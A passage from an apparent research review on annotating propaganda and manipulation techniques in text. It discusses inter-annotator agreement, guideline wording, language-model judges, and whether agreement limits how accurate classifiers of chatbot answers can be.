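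Consequential oversimplification, better known as the slippery slope, normally means rejecting a proposal by predicting a chain of disasters. The 2023 guideline extends it to chains of good results, such as the claim that if Europe stops buying Russian gas, Russia will go bankrupt and the war will end. Under this wording, an over-optimistic sales pitch breaks the same rule as a scare story. This is sensible for a ban on manipulation, but many people who read only the technique's name would not expect it to cover good results.

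The rule that annotators should ignore whether a claim is true also affects what counts as a violation. The guideline's example of loaded language is "Russian invasion of Ukraine". Annotators should mark "Russian invasion" because, according to the guideline, "invasion" can be loaded and "Russian" adds to the load, while "of Ukraine" does not. Russia did invade Ukraine, but a chatbot under a ban on loaded language would have to find a weaker word for the event, which a reader might reasonably find more misleading.

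The Slavic taxonomy's two additions would widen a ban further. Its example of an appeal to pity is an argument that a jury must acquit a defendant because his ten children would otherwise have no parent at home. In 2023, an annotator could have labelled this "other", a category for persuasive text that fits no definition. A ban on the named techniques would have covered the argument only after the change.

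False equivalence means treating very different cases as equal because they share one feature. The taxonomy's example is an argument that strict limits on abortion will create an illegal trade, just as limits on the hours of alcohol sales did. Whether this is a false equivalence or a fair comparison depends on how people respond to the two kinds of limit. Annotators need outside knowledge to decide that, which the 2023 guideline forbids them to use. By adding the label, the organisers moved their scheme slightly from a form rule towards a relevance rule.

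### Labelling techniques or intentions

To see whether a scheme based on purpose is harder to apply than one based on technique, Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*. They used English tweets about the war in Ukraine from the corpus of Maarouf and colleagues. Five annotators described in their own words the intention behind each of 300 tweets. GPT-4 grouped the descriptions, and the team turned the groups into 17 labels under five broad intentions, such as shifting blame, building consent and confusing the audience. The technique-based scheme, which Sahitaj and colleagues published in 2025, has 17 labels for the usual kinds of technique.

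Stähelin and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on techniques (kappa 0.594) than on intentions (0.309). They conclude that techniques are easier to label consistently, and that annotators disagreed about intentions because several were plausible at once. Three annotators thought one tweet was meant to delegitimise an opponent, two thought it was meant to shift blame, and two thought it was meant to distort reality. All seven could be right, since an author can have more than one aim.

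The two figures are less comparable than they look. The researchers calculated agreement only on tweets that counted as propaganda, about 100 for each scheme, and used different tweets for the two schemes to balance the labels in each. They don't say in the body of the paper whether the same people applied both schemes. Sahitaj and colleagues also developed a procedure in which a language model suggests labels and people check them, and Stähelin and colleagues report that it raises agreement. If the annotators who reached 0.594 agreement worked from such suggestions, some of their agreement came from the model.

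Both figures also leave out the decision that matters most for a ban, which is whether a tweet is propaganda at all, because annotators only named the main technique or intention in tweets already classed as propaganda. If a developer banned all 17 intentions, the seven annotators above would all block the tweet. The low kappa is a problem only for a developer who bans some intentions and permits others, or who has to tell users which part of the rule they broke.

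Stähelin and colleagues also combined the technique labels into five broad groups, added a sixth for harmless tweets, and had four people assign test tweets to these groups. Alpha rose to 0.78, which they describe as one of the highest results in the literature. But these annotators could see the detailed technique labels while they worked. Someone who sees the label "flag-waving" on a tweet can easily put it under patriotic appeals, so the result partly measures whether four people sort the names of techniques in the same way.

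The researchers then tested four small language models on the broad categories of each scheme, with and without extra training on labelled tweets, and with two types of prompt. This gave 16 comparisons between the schemes. They report consistently higher scores for techniques, but this holds on only one of their two measures. The technique scheme was ahead in 15 of the 16 comparisons on macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, but in only ten on weighted F1, where common categories count for more. The best weighted F1 score was higher for intentions (0.685) than for techniques (0.661).

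Half the test tweets were harmless, so under either scheme a model could raise its weighted F1 a lot just by recognising those. The models also chose among six broad categories, while the kappas of 0.309 and 0.594 measure agreement on the detailed labels. We therefore can't conclude that a scheme with half the agreement gives equally good classifiers. With only 200 test tweets per scheme, small differences in the scores also mean little.

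### When every team writes its own guideline

Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues (2024) came close to testing what happens when people use the same labels with different guidelines in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*. They collected 15,000 Facebook posts about Israel's war on Gaza in English, French, Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. They fixed the labels and gave an example of each, but 17 teams wrote their own guidelines. Sixteen teams labelled bias, with seven options such as "unbiased" and "biased against Palestine". Six teams labelled posts as "propaganda", "not propaganda", "unclear" or "not applicable".

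Annotators agreed about twice as well with their own team as with other teams. The average kappa for bias was 0.445 within teams and 0.219 between teams. For propaganda, the averages were 0.401 and 0.191.

Annotators in different teams agreed on which posts were propaganda not much more often than chance would predict, which is a problem for anyone who wants to enforce a ban on it. When an annotator in one team labelled a post as propaganda, an annotator in another team did the same roughly 55% of the time. Annotators used the label for 46% of posts across the whole task, so random labelling at that rate would have produced a match about 46% of the time.

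The table shows the results for bias from four of the 16 teams. The organisers also scored each guideline on a checklist of eight items, such as whether it gave examples and explained how to handle ambiguous posts.

| Team | Checklist items met | Kappa within the team | Kappa with other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 7 | 0.788 | 0.277 |
| JusticeLeague | 4 | 0.644 | 0.199 |
| Sina | 3 | 0.614 | 0.118 |
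| The Lexicon Ladies | 7 | 0.372 | 0.291 |
| Average of all 16 teams | 6.1 | 0.445 | 0.219 |

NLPColab's 21 annotators reached a kappa of 0.788, close to Krippendorff's standard for reliable data. A large group can therefore apply a label like "biased against Israel" consistently, even on a bitterly divisive subject. But other teams agreed slightly less with NLPColab's labels than with those of The Lexicon Ladies, whose members agreed with one another less than half as well as NLPColab's did. The Sina team also had one of the highest internal agreement scores and one of the lowest with other teams.

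High agreement within a team shows only that its members interpret the label the same way. A chatbot developer and an outside auditor could each write a guideline for "appeals to prejudice", train their staff well and report a kappa of almost 0.8, yet still disagree about which answers break the rule.

The teams differed in more than the wording of their guidelines. Each team had its own training and discussions, and its members often had a similar background. Many annotators read posts in machine translation, and some teams may have joined because they already had strong views on the war. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that this self-selection could have influenced the labels. They also calculated agreement within teams on one set of posts and agreement between teams on another, although they drew both sets from the same batches. They would have had to assign annotators to guidelines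 at random to isolate the effect of wording.

The checklist scores don't explain the differences in agreement either. For bias, the five teams that met all eight items had an average kappa of 0.35, while the four teams that met only three or four averaged 0.51. For propaganda, the only team with a perfect checklist score had the lowest agreement, at 0.128. For instance, the checklist records whether a guideline has a section on ambiguity, but not whether that section would help annotators decide a case. A short guideline with one blunt rule may also produce more agreement than a careful one that requires several judgements.

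The labels suggest how annotators may have interpreted a vague term. For each of 1,800 posts, the organisers counted how many teams chose each label. The more teams labelled a post as biased against Palestine, the more labelled it as propaganda (a correlation of 0.74), but labels for bias against Israel had almost no correlation with labels for propaganda (−0.07). The posts may really have differed in this way, or some annotators may have used the word "propaganda" mainly for one side's messages. If the organisers had required every team to use one definition that listed the features of propaganda, someone could have checked which explanation was right.

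### How much a longer definition helps

An experiment on hate speech did assign annotators to guidelines at random. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had 60 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They divided them into three groups of 20:

| What annotators received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
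| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| The question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria and a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given only a short definition did no better than those asked for their personal opinion. Within each group, people also disagreed about much the same tweets, which suggests that those with the definition fell back on their own views. Many published rules on manipulation are about that short, so if the result carries over, annotators given only one of those rules will mostly report what they personally find manipulative.

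Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to distinguish two aims. Researchers who want to know what people think of a text should encourage annotators to give their own opinions and treat disagreement as a finding. Companies that want to enforce a policy should write down one view in detail and have annotators apply it. Disagreement is then a sign that someone has misapplied the guideline or that it has a gap. A ban on appeals to bias belongs with the second aim. Social media companies already work this way. For example, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators in 2021.

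A detailed guideline isn't enough to ensure agreement, though. The annotators in the 2023 propaganda campaign had 60 pages of guidelines, and their agreement reached an alpha of only 0.342. Their task was much harder, since they had to find passages in long articles and choose among 23 labels, while the hate speech group answered one yes-or-no question about each tweet. A fairer test for a ban would randomly assign annotators a short or a detailed rule on appeals to bias and ask them only whether each chatbot answer breaks it.

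The kappa of 0.78 also doesn't show that the detailed guideline defined hate speech correctly. A guideline that defined it as any tweet containing one of 50 listed words could have produced even higher agreement, but annotators would have flagged tweets that quoted a slur to complain about it and missed politely worded threats.

### Asking about the feature or about the rule

Whether annotators think they are describing a text or judging it affects their labels, even when the definition stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes covering clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

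Some participants saw only the list of three features and said whether each was present. If they found any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Other participants saw the code and said whether the item violated it. In each setting, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 items. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, because an item violates the code whenever it has any of the features.

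People found fewer violations when they were judging the rule. On average, the share of people who found a violation differed by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and by less than 8 points for clothes and forum comments. The participants who judged the rule also had to give reasons, and for 11 of the 12 features they were less likely to say the feature was present.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement might harm someone. Wrongly calling a dog large is harmless, but wrongly calling it a violation could lead to someone losing their home. They ruled out a few simpler explanations. The gap remained when they told the group that judged features what the judgement was for. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict before or after the reasons.

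Like the people who saw only features, the annotators of the propaganda corpora recorded whether an article contained an appeal to fear, and nothing happened to the writer if they said yes. If a developer trains a classifier on those labels and uses it to block answers, it will probably block more than people would if they knew they were enforcing a rule. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on their own data, models trained on descriptions of features wrongly flagged violations more often than models trained on direct judgements in all four settings.

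The effect appears modest for text. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of forum comments, compared with 37.8% of meals. But with 20 people in each group, the researchers could detect only large differences on any one comment. The gap may also differ for a chatbot's answers, because annotators might have less sympathy for a machine than for a forum user whose comment is removed.

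We can't tell from the experiment how a purpose rule would work. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted features that a model could plausibly recognise, so they left out those that depend on someone's state of mind, such as "sexually provocative" in the dress code. A rule against text that is meant to bypass reasoning depends on the kind of feature they left out.

### Changing the instructions to a language model

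A language-model judge gets its guideline as a prompt, so a developer can change the rule in minutes without training any staff. The tweet study by Stähelin and colleagues shows how much a small change can matter. They used two prompts with the same scheme and the same definitions of a violation. In one, they told the model to choose a broad category straight away. In the other, they told it to name the main technique or intention first and then the category.

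Before any extra training, the models usually did worse when they had to name a technique or intention first. Weighted F1 fell in seven of the eight comparisons across four models and two schemes. On the technique scheme, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 dropped from 0.554 to 0.192. Asking for a technique or intention first also produced more false alarms. Stähelin and colleagues suggest that picking a technique committed a model to treating the tweet as propaganda.

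Without extra training, the models relied heavily on words such as "Nazi" and "genocide", and often labelled tweets as propaganda when the people tweeting were only reporting or criticising such language. After training on 210 labelled tweets, the score improved in five of the eight comparisons when the models named the technique or intention first, and false alarms became much rarer.

This makes it hard to say how a language-model judge will apply a written rule. A company could keep every definition in its policy, change only the order of the questions and get a very different number of violations. All four models were small, and a larger one may be much more consistent. A developer can test for this by running several equally faithful versions of the policy on the same outputs and counting how many verdicts change. If many do, a published violation rate depends partly on the choice of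 prompt.

### What a more reliable wording can lose

A developer who wants higher agreement will be tempted to choose a form rule, because annotators can apply it without looking up facts or guessing at motives. To illustrate the drawback with an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an appeal to bias and 900 are legitimate.

Under the form rule, two annotators each flag 300 answers and agree on 285 of them, which gives a kappa of 0.93. Suppose each annotator's 300 include 90 of the 100 real appeals to bias, and the other 210 are answers like the one about the vaccine, where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Then 70% of each annotator's flags are wrong despite this high agreement.

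Under the relevance rule, each annotator flags 100 answers, and 70 of them are appeals to bias. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 50 flags, and kappa will be 0.44. By the usual standards, these labels are too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. But each annotator flags only 30 legitimate answers instead of 210.

However, annotators using the relevance rule each miss 30 of the 100 appeals to bias, while those using the form rule miss only ten. A developer who sends flagged answers to a second reviewer might therefore prefer the form rule. A developer who uses the form rule and blocks every flagged answer automatically would withhold a lot of good medical advice. Developers can't use kappa to choose between the rules because it compares the annotators only with each other.

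The numbers in this example are made up, and a relevance rule could do much worse. If annotators don't have the facts they need, they may flag whatever they disbelieve, which would make the rule unreliable and unfair. A developer could give them the relevant facts or split the rule into conditions they can check separately, but that adds work to every decision.

The mistakes of a form rule are at least easy to see. Röttger and colleagues point out that when a company writes its view into a detailed guideline, people can read it and object. Anyone who reads the form rule can notice that it forbids telling parents what most doctors recommend. Under the relevance rule, a critic would have to go through individual decisions to find which accurate statements the annotators had blocked.

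## Does annotator agreement limit how accurate a classifier can be?

Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy. By this reasoning, if two people give a text the same label only 70% of the time, a classifier shouldn't be expected to be right more than 70% of the time. A developer could then use the agreement figures in the earlier sections to tell how accurate a filter for appeals to bias could be.

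People use the word "ceiling" to make three claims. The first is that a classifier can't match an annotator more often than annotators match each other, which is false. The second is that the test labels limit how accurate anyone can show a classifier to be. This is true, but the limit is rarely equal to the agreement figure. The third is that where no fact settles whether a text appeals to bias, a classifier can only be accurate about people's opinions. This may well be right for some texts, but we can't tell which ones from agreement figures.

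### Can a classifier match annotators better than they match each other?

Computational linguists had long assumed that annotator agreement limits how accurate a classifier can be. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) made this the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*. They had 83 native speakers label 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets got a second label, from the same annotator or a different one. They then trained classifiers on larger and larger portions of the tweets and compared the classifiers' alpha with the annotators'.

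In Polish, the classifier peaked at 0.536 after 150,000 tweets, just below the annotators' 0.571. In Slovenian it levelled off at 0.459, against 0.485. Mozetič and colleagues took this as support for the idea that annotator agreement limits classifier performance. But the Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378, slightly above the annotators' 0.367, and the German one beat the annotators' 0.344 even with little training data. The researchers set these cases aside because they consider agreement below 0.4 too low to be a useful estimate of the limit. By that rule, their hypothesis wouldn't apply to the six-language propaganda campaign either, where alpha was 0.342.

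Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for evidence that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can perform. They and a professional search service found several papers that stated this, some by leading researchers, but none that cited a source for it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836.

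One counterexample refutes a universal claim if the comparison is fair. Some of these comparisons aren't, because most of the papers scored systems by F1 and annotators by an agreement measure such as kappa. The two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators pick a few phrases out of a long text. One of the systems detected lies in trial testimony, a task on which people's kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. But a court can sometimes establish whether a witness lied without asking annotators, and appeals to bias seldom have an outside check of that kind.

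*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided mismatched measures by simulating the whole process. In the simplest version, each item is a random number, and the higher the number, the more likely each of two annotators is to flag the item. Both annotators label 100 test items. Each also labels half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learns from the combined labels. Over 100 runs, the average F1 was 0.67 between the model and the annotators and 0.58 between the two annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and the annotators and 0.16 between the two annotators.

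The two simulated annotators follow the same formula, so they could also represent one person labelling the test items twice. This means an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels isn't an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy either.

Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, changed how consistent they were, hid from the model a second number that influenced the annotators, and made the model's own answers partly random. The model still did better in 46 of 54 combinations, and all eight failures came when it lacked the second number. Different thresholds widened its lead because it learned a threshold between the two, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. A classifier trained on labels from one annotator who marks sparingly and another who marks freely could benefit in the same way.

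The hidden number is the condition that matters most for a ban on appeals to bias. In the simulations it counted at most half as much as the number the model was given. A classifier given only a chatbot's answer may lack much more information, such as whether burglaries in the area have actually doubled. If the annotators have this information and the classifier doesn't, the classifier may well agree with them less often than they agree with each other.

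People still treat annotator agreement as a ceiling on classifier accuracy. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a kappa of 0.506 among three annotators as the ceiling for a program that sorts messages to chatbots into collaborative and directive ones. The program scored below that, with kappas from 0.199 to 0.395 depending on the task. But in *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026), a classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on several labels, and in some cases better.

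### How high is the ceiling?

For a yes-or-no label, we can work out how well the best classifier could match annotators. Suppose a share $p$ of a large pool of annotators would flag a particular answer. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both flag it or neither does, which has probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a share $p$ of annotators apply a label to an item, a classifier does best by giving the more popular answer, which matches a randomly drawn annotator with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use the same reasoning in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, which is the average of $\min(p, 1-p)$ over all items.

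If 80% of annotators would flag an answer, two random annotators agree on it with probability 0.68 (0.64 that both flag it plus 0.04 that neither does). A classifier that flags it matches a random annotator with probability 0.80. The classifier does better because it always gives the majority label, which an annotator gives only 80% of the time.

Real collections contain both clear and divisive answers. If $A$ is the average agreement over all of them and $C$ is the best average match a classifier can reach, then

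$$A \;\leq\; C \;\leq\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The left-hand side holds because the popular label matches an annotator's label at least as often as another annotator's label does. The right-hand side comes from the agreement on one answer, which is $a = 1 - 2q(1-q)$, where $q = \max(p, 1-p)$. Solving for $q$ gives $(1 + \sqrt{2a-1})/2$. This curve flattens as $a$ rises, so for a given average agreement, the classifier's best match is highest when annotators agree equally often on every answer.

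With $A$ = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and the upper limit on accuracy is 0.80. A classifier can reach this limit if annotators split 80 to 20 on every answer. If they instead all agree on 36% of the answers and split evenly on the other 64%, average agreement is still 0.68, but no classifier can match annotators more than 68% of the time. The lowest possible ceiling on accuracy is therefore equal to the average agreement.

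A developer needs more than three annotators per answer to find out where the ceiling lies between 0.68 and 0.80. Three annotators would be unanimous on 52% of the answers whether every answer split 80 to 20 or some answers were clear and the rest evenly divided. Five would be unanimous on 33% in the first case and 40% in the second.

If annotators flag half of all answers, an agreement of 0.68 corresponds to a kappa of 0.36, and the classifier's accuracy limit of 0.80 corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. For a balanced label like this, a classifier's highest possible kappa is the square root of the annotators' kappa. In the simulation by Richie and colleagues, the annotators' kappa was 0.16, which gives a limit of 0.40. The model reached about 0.35.

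When violations are rare, even the best possible classifier may be only slightly more accurate than one that never flags anything. Annotators A and B from the earlier example agreed on 88% of answers, so the best classifier could match people like them at most 94% of the time. A classifier that never flags anything would match them 90% of the time.

In the film dialogues labelled by Wang and colleagues, two annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a conversation was manipulative. At that rate of agreement, the best possible classifier would match an annotator's label between 82% and 90% of the time. A more direct method treats the votes on each conversation as the true split of opinion, and gives 91%. This estimate is too high because three annotators can all call a conversation manipulative when a fifth of the pool would call it harmless. Ishida and colleagues prove that estimates of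 this kind are biased, and that the bias shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

### One agreement figure, two explanations

An agreement of 0.68 can arise in two very different ways. In the first, every chatbot answer either does or doesn't appeal to bias, and each annotator independently gets 20% of the answers wrong. Two annotators are then both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the answers. A classifier that is always right would score only 0.80 when measured against a random annotator, because 20% of the annotator's labels are wrong.

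Now suppose there is no correct label beyond what people think. After careful reading, 80% of annotators take one view of each answer and 20% take the other. Agreement is again 0.68, and a classifier that always gives the majority view again scores 0.80, but here that score only means that it agrees with the larger group.

If annotators are making mistakes, the classifier blocks the answers it should, and anyone who objects is wrong. If they hold different views, one person in five could object to any given decision after careful thought. The agreement figures and the classifier's score are the same either way. Collecting more votes on each answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since the votes would split 80 to 20 in both.

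### What can test labels prove?

If annotators do make independent mistakes, classifiers' scores differ by less than their true accuracies do. With annotators who are wrong 20% of the time, a perfect classifier scores 0.80 against one annotator's labels, and a classifier that is 95% accurate scores 0.77. The two would be hard to tell apart on 200 test answers, because chance alone often moves a score by three points. A developer could use more test answers, or improve the labels by taking a majority vote. With the same annotators, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three annotators and 94% with five, so a perfect classifier would score about 0.90 or 0.94.

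*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the highest score a model can reach from how well single annotators match the combined label. In the example with 20% errors, an annotator matches the majority vote of a group of three that includes them 84% of the time, while a perfect classifier matches it 90%. The researchers warn that models may exceed these bounds because the bounds are estimates, but in this example a perfect classifier would exceed the bound even if the estimate were exact.

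In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) tried to find the highest classifier score that a dataset could support. Annotators had rated the dataset's 343 web pages for how controversial they were, and a classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a random controversial page above a random uncontroversial one. Foley simulated a human competitor by drawing one annotator's label for each page, and simulated the truth by drawing another. The simulated human had a median score of 0.852, and the best published classifier already had 0.856. Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels.

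That conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions, since other ways of simulating people and truth gave medians from 0.639 to 0.890. A simulated person who sometimes gives the minority label also isn't the best possible classifier, so a program could legitimately do better. But Foley's warning makes sense when researchers have tried many classifiers on the same few hundred test items, because the best score is then partly luck.

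Estimates of the lowest possible error can also be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports an image classifier whose test error was lower than the minimum estimated with the method of Ishida and colleagues. One likely reason is that the annotators whose votes were used for the estimate were less certain than they needed to be. Their uncertainty limits how well a classifier can predict their votes, but not how well it can match a more reliable standard.

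Labels can't test a classifier on answers where the annotators are only guessing. Suppose the annotators all give the right label on 36% of the answers and toss a coin on the other 64%. A perfect classifier would match 68% of their labels, and so would one that is right on the 36% and wrong on all the rest. Adding more test answers or annotators would not distinguish the two classifiers.

### Are the disagreements mistakes?

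Many researchers treat disagreement as error. For instance, in *When Annotators Disagree*, Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues use agreement between annotators to estimate the pattern of wrong labels, so that a classifier can learn despite them. This approach assumes that each item has a correct label, which annotators sometimes miss.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this assumption often fails for language. A text may be ambiguous, an annotator may be unsure, people may hold different opinions, or several labels may be correct. She prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. She recommends that researchers publish the unconsolidated labels and test classifiers against the full spread of answers instead of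 one gold label.

Plank acknowledges that annotators make mistakes, such as slips of attention, and calls separating these from legitimate variation an open problem. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not label observed variation as either one in advance. That seems the safest policy for appeals to bias, because the expert who checked the 2024 meme labels found many clear omissions, while the annotators of the Italian tweets still stood by many conflicting readings after long discussion.

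How much annotators can legitimately disagree also depends on the rule. Under a form rule, an annotator who passes the reply about the vaccine has made a mistake, but under a relevance rule, two careful annotators may reach different verdicts. A developer can therefore remove some legitimate disagreement by choosing a different rule.

If the variation is legitimate, many people will disagree with even a classifier that always picks the majority label. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues observe in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that classifiers for toxic comments and misinformation often score well on standard measures but are poorly received in practice. The majority label also depends on who the annotators are. If 80% of one group would flag an answer but only 30% of another would, a classifier that follows the first group's majority will flag it, and most of the second group will think that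 is wrong.

### How to tell a slip from a settled view

One way to tell random mistakes from settled views is to have the same person label the same answers again after they have forgotten their first labels. Annotators who make random mistakes on 20% of the answers will repeat only 68% of their own labels, while those with settled views will repeat nearly all of them.

Mozetič and colleagues' tweet data contain both kinds of disagreement. Two annotators labelled over 90% of the German tweets. Each annotator's alpha with their own earlier labels was 0.590 and 0.760 respectively, so both were somewhat inconsistent. But alpha between annotators was only 0.344, and random slips around a shared standard can't explain such a large gap.

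A stable view can still be a mistake. The annotators in the 2023 propaganda campaign who misread "causal oversimplification" might have done so every time, in which case repeat labelling would have made them look reliable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has the same problem. Its statistical model separates the effects of difficult items, annotators' personal tendencies, and pairs of annotators who regularly agree or clash. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies and pairings. The researchers interpret this as systematic human variation, but two people who misread a definition in the same way would also regularly agree.

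Annotators can also be inconsistent without being careless. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label each with a function, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had designed the scheme. In two of the myths, many of the changes were the same function starting one step earlier or later. Shvets sees this as a reader reinterpreting the text. The study is weak evidence about annotators who follow a guideline, because it tested only one person, who had names for the functions but no definitions.

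Another approach is to let annotators choose several labels when they are torn, as *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did when it asked whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators chose just one label in 83% of their responses. Much of the variation therefore came from people who each gave a clear answer but disagreed with each other, though those answers could still be wrong.

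Discussion and explanation can expose mistakes that the annotators themselves acknowledge. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), which uses the same kind of task, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations made sense. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected on rereading their own work, and to 0.69 after they used the other annotators' verdicts.

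The rise to 0.50 is good evidence of slips, since annotators withdrew their own labels. The further rise to 0.69 is harder to interpret, because if colleagues can strike out a label they disagree with, agreement will go up even when the label was a reasonable minority view.

An expert is also an annotator, so even with expert review, someone has to decide who is right when the expert and the team disagree. In the meme campaign, agreement within the team didn't predict the expert's verdicts. A developer could have two experts label the same answers separately. If the experts had not trained together and still agreed much more often than ordinary annotators do, that would suggest the labels have correct answers. If they disagreed as often as ordinary annotators, training more annotators to their standard would probably not resolve much of the disagreement.

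### How accurate could the annotators be?

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a limit on annotators' accuracy from how often they agree, for cases where the right labels are unknown. It assumes that every item has a right label, called the oracle label. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. The paper also assumes that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on items that another annotator got right, so the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their average agreement.

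For an agreement of 0.68, this gives a limit of 0.82. With a yes-or-no label and a large pool of annotators, the derivation above gives a slightly lower limit of 0.80. No classifier can match these annotators more than 80% of the time, even if it always outputs the right label.

The assumption can fail when annotators have different thresholds. Take 100 borderline answers, half of which appeal to bias. A cautious annotator flags none of them and a zealous one flags them all. Each is right on 50, but they never agree, so the square-root rule would put their average accuracy at zero. Xu and colleagues have a stricter version that avoids this result by counting each annotator as agreeing with themselves. But with few annotators it gives only a loose limit. For two people who agree 68% of the time, it allows an average accuracy of up to 0.92.

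They also derive a lower limit on a classifier's accuracy, which is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined labels. The limit holds if, when a combined label is wrong, the classifier is more likely to be right than to repeat the same wrong label. On a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, they calculated that the average annotator was at most 90.4% accurate and the best model at least 91.9% accurate. They were over 99.9% confident that the model was more accurate. That figure accounts for the limited number of test items, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

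Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, where the most common colour or shape can be found by counting, and the assumptions held. For other tasks, they recommend collecting a small set of oracle labels where possible.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

A classifier trained on annotators' labels may well learn to repeat their mistakes. If it does, its agreement with the annotators is weak evidence of its accuracy.

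Suppose all annotators give the wrong label to the same 10% of answers, and each independently mislabels about 23% of the rest. Any two of them still agree on 68% of all answers. A perfect classifier matches a random annotator only 69% of the time, while a classifier that copies the shared mistakes but is otherwise perfect matches 79% of the time. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second, although it is wrong on a tenth of the answers. Adding annotators doesn't help, because the majority vote will also be wrong on that tenth.

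Annotators who follow one guideline and meet every week have many chances to pick up the same mistake. If the guideline doesn't mention anchoring with a high price, for example, they may all let it pass. They may also all miss an appeal to a prejudice they share, and the more effective the appeal is, the less likely they are to notice it. Da San Martino and colleagues noticed the same problem with people's own opinions.

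Mistakes can also coincide because some items are harder than others. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Shi, Ramakrishnan and colleagues) describes a system Meta uses to infer true labels from several people's answers. The system lets labellers' accuracy vary with the score a classifier gave each item. A method that assumes everyone has the same error rate on every item would be too confident about the difficult ones.

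A developer can get some labels that don't depend on annotators by writing the answers that the classifier is tested on. If one of those answers cites an invented survey in which 92% of experts recommend a product, the developer knows that the appeal to authority is false, even if every annotator believes it. This works for made-up facts, but the developer still has to rely on people's judgement to decide whether a true fact about burglaries is relevant enough to justify frightening a customer.

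## How closely do current classifiers and language-model judges match human labels?

Agreement with human labels depends mostly on how hard the examples are. Classifiers can separate crude propaganda from neutral reporting about as reliably as trained people, and a language-model judge can do well on clear examples of manipulation. Scores are much lower on ordinary news sentences and borderline chatbot replies, and for borderline replies it is often unclear whose labels a judge should match.

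### Scores on propaganda techniques

Researchers usually report F1, which falls with both wrong and missed labels. The two common ways to average it across the 23 techniques are micro-F1, which pools all the labels first and so gives more weight to frequent techniques such as loaded language, and macro-F1, which weights every technique equally.

In the 2020 shared task on news, the best system for naming techniques scored 0.62, but the organisers had already marked the passages that contained one. In 2023, systems had to identify which of 23 techniques, if any, each paragraph contained. The best micro-F1 was about 0.38 for English and 0.55 for Italian.

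Recent English scores are similar. Kmainasi and colleagues tested systems on 3,993 English news sentences and 1,326 Arabic texts, also with 23 techniques. Their best classifier, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model trained on labelled examples, had a micro-F1 of 0.392 on English and 0.582 on Arabic. Given instructions but no training examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.276 on English and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.284. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these two scores don't measure the best current performance.

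The Arabic score is less impressive than it looks because a program that gives every Arabic text the most common label scores 0.466. The same method scores only 0.162 in English. GPT-5 scored at most 0.358 on Arabic, which is worse than this program.

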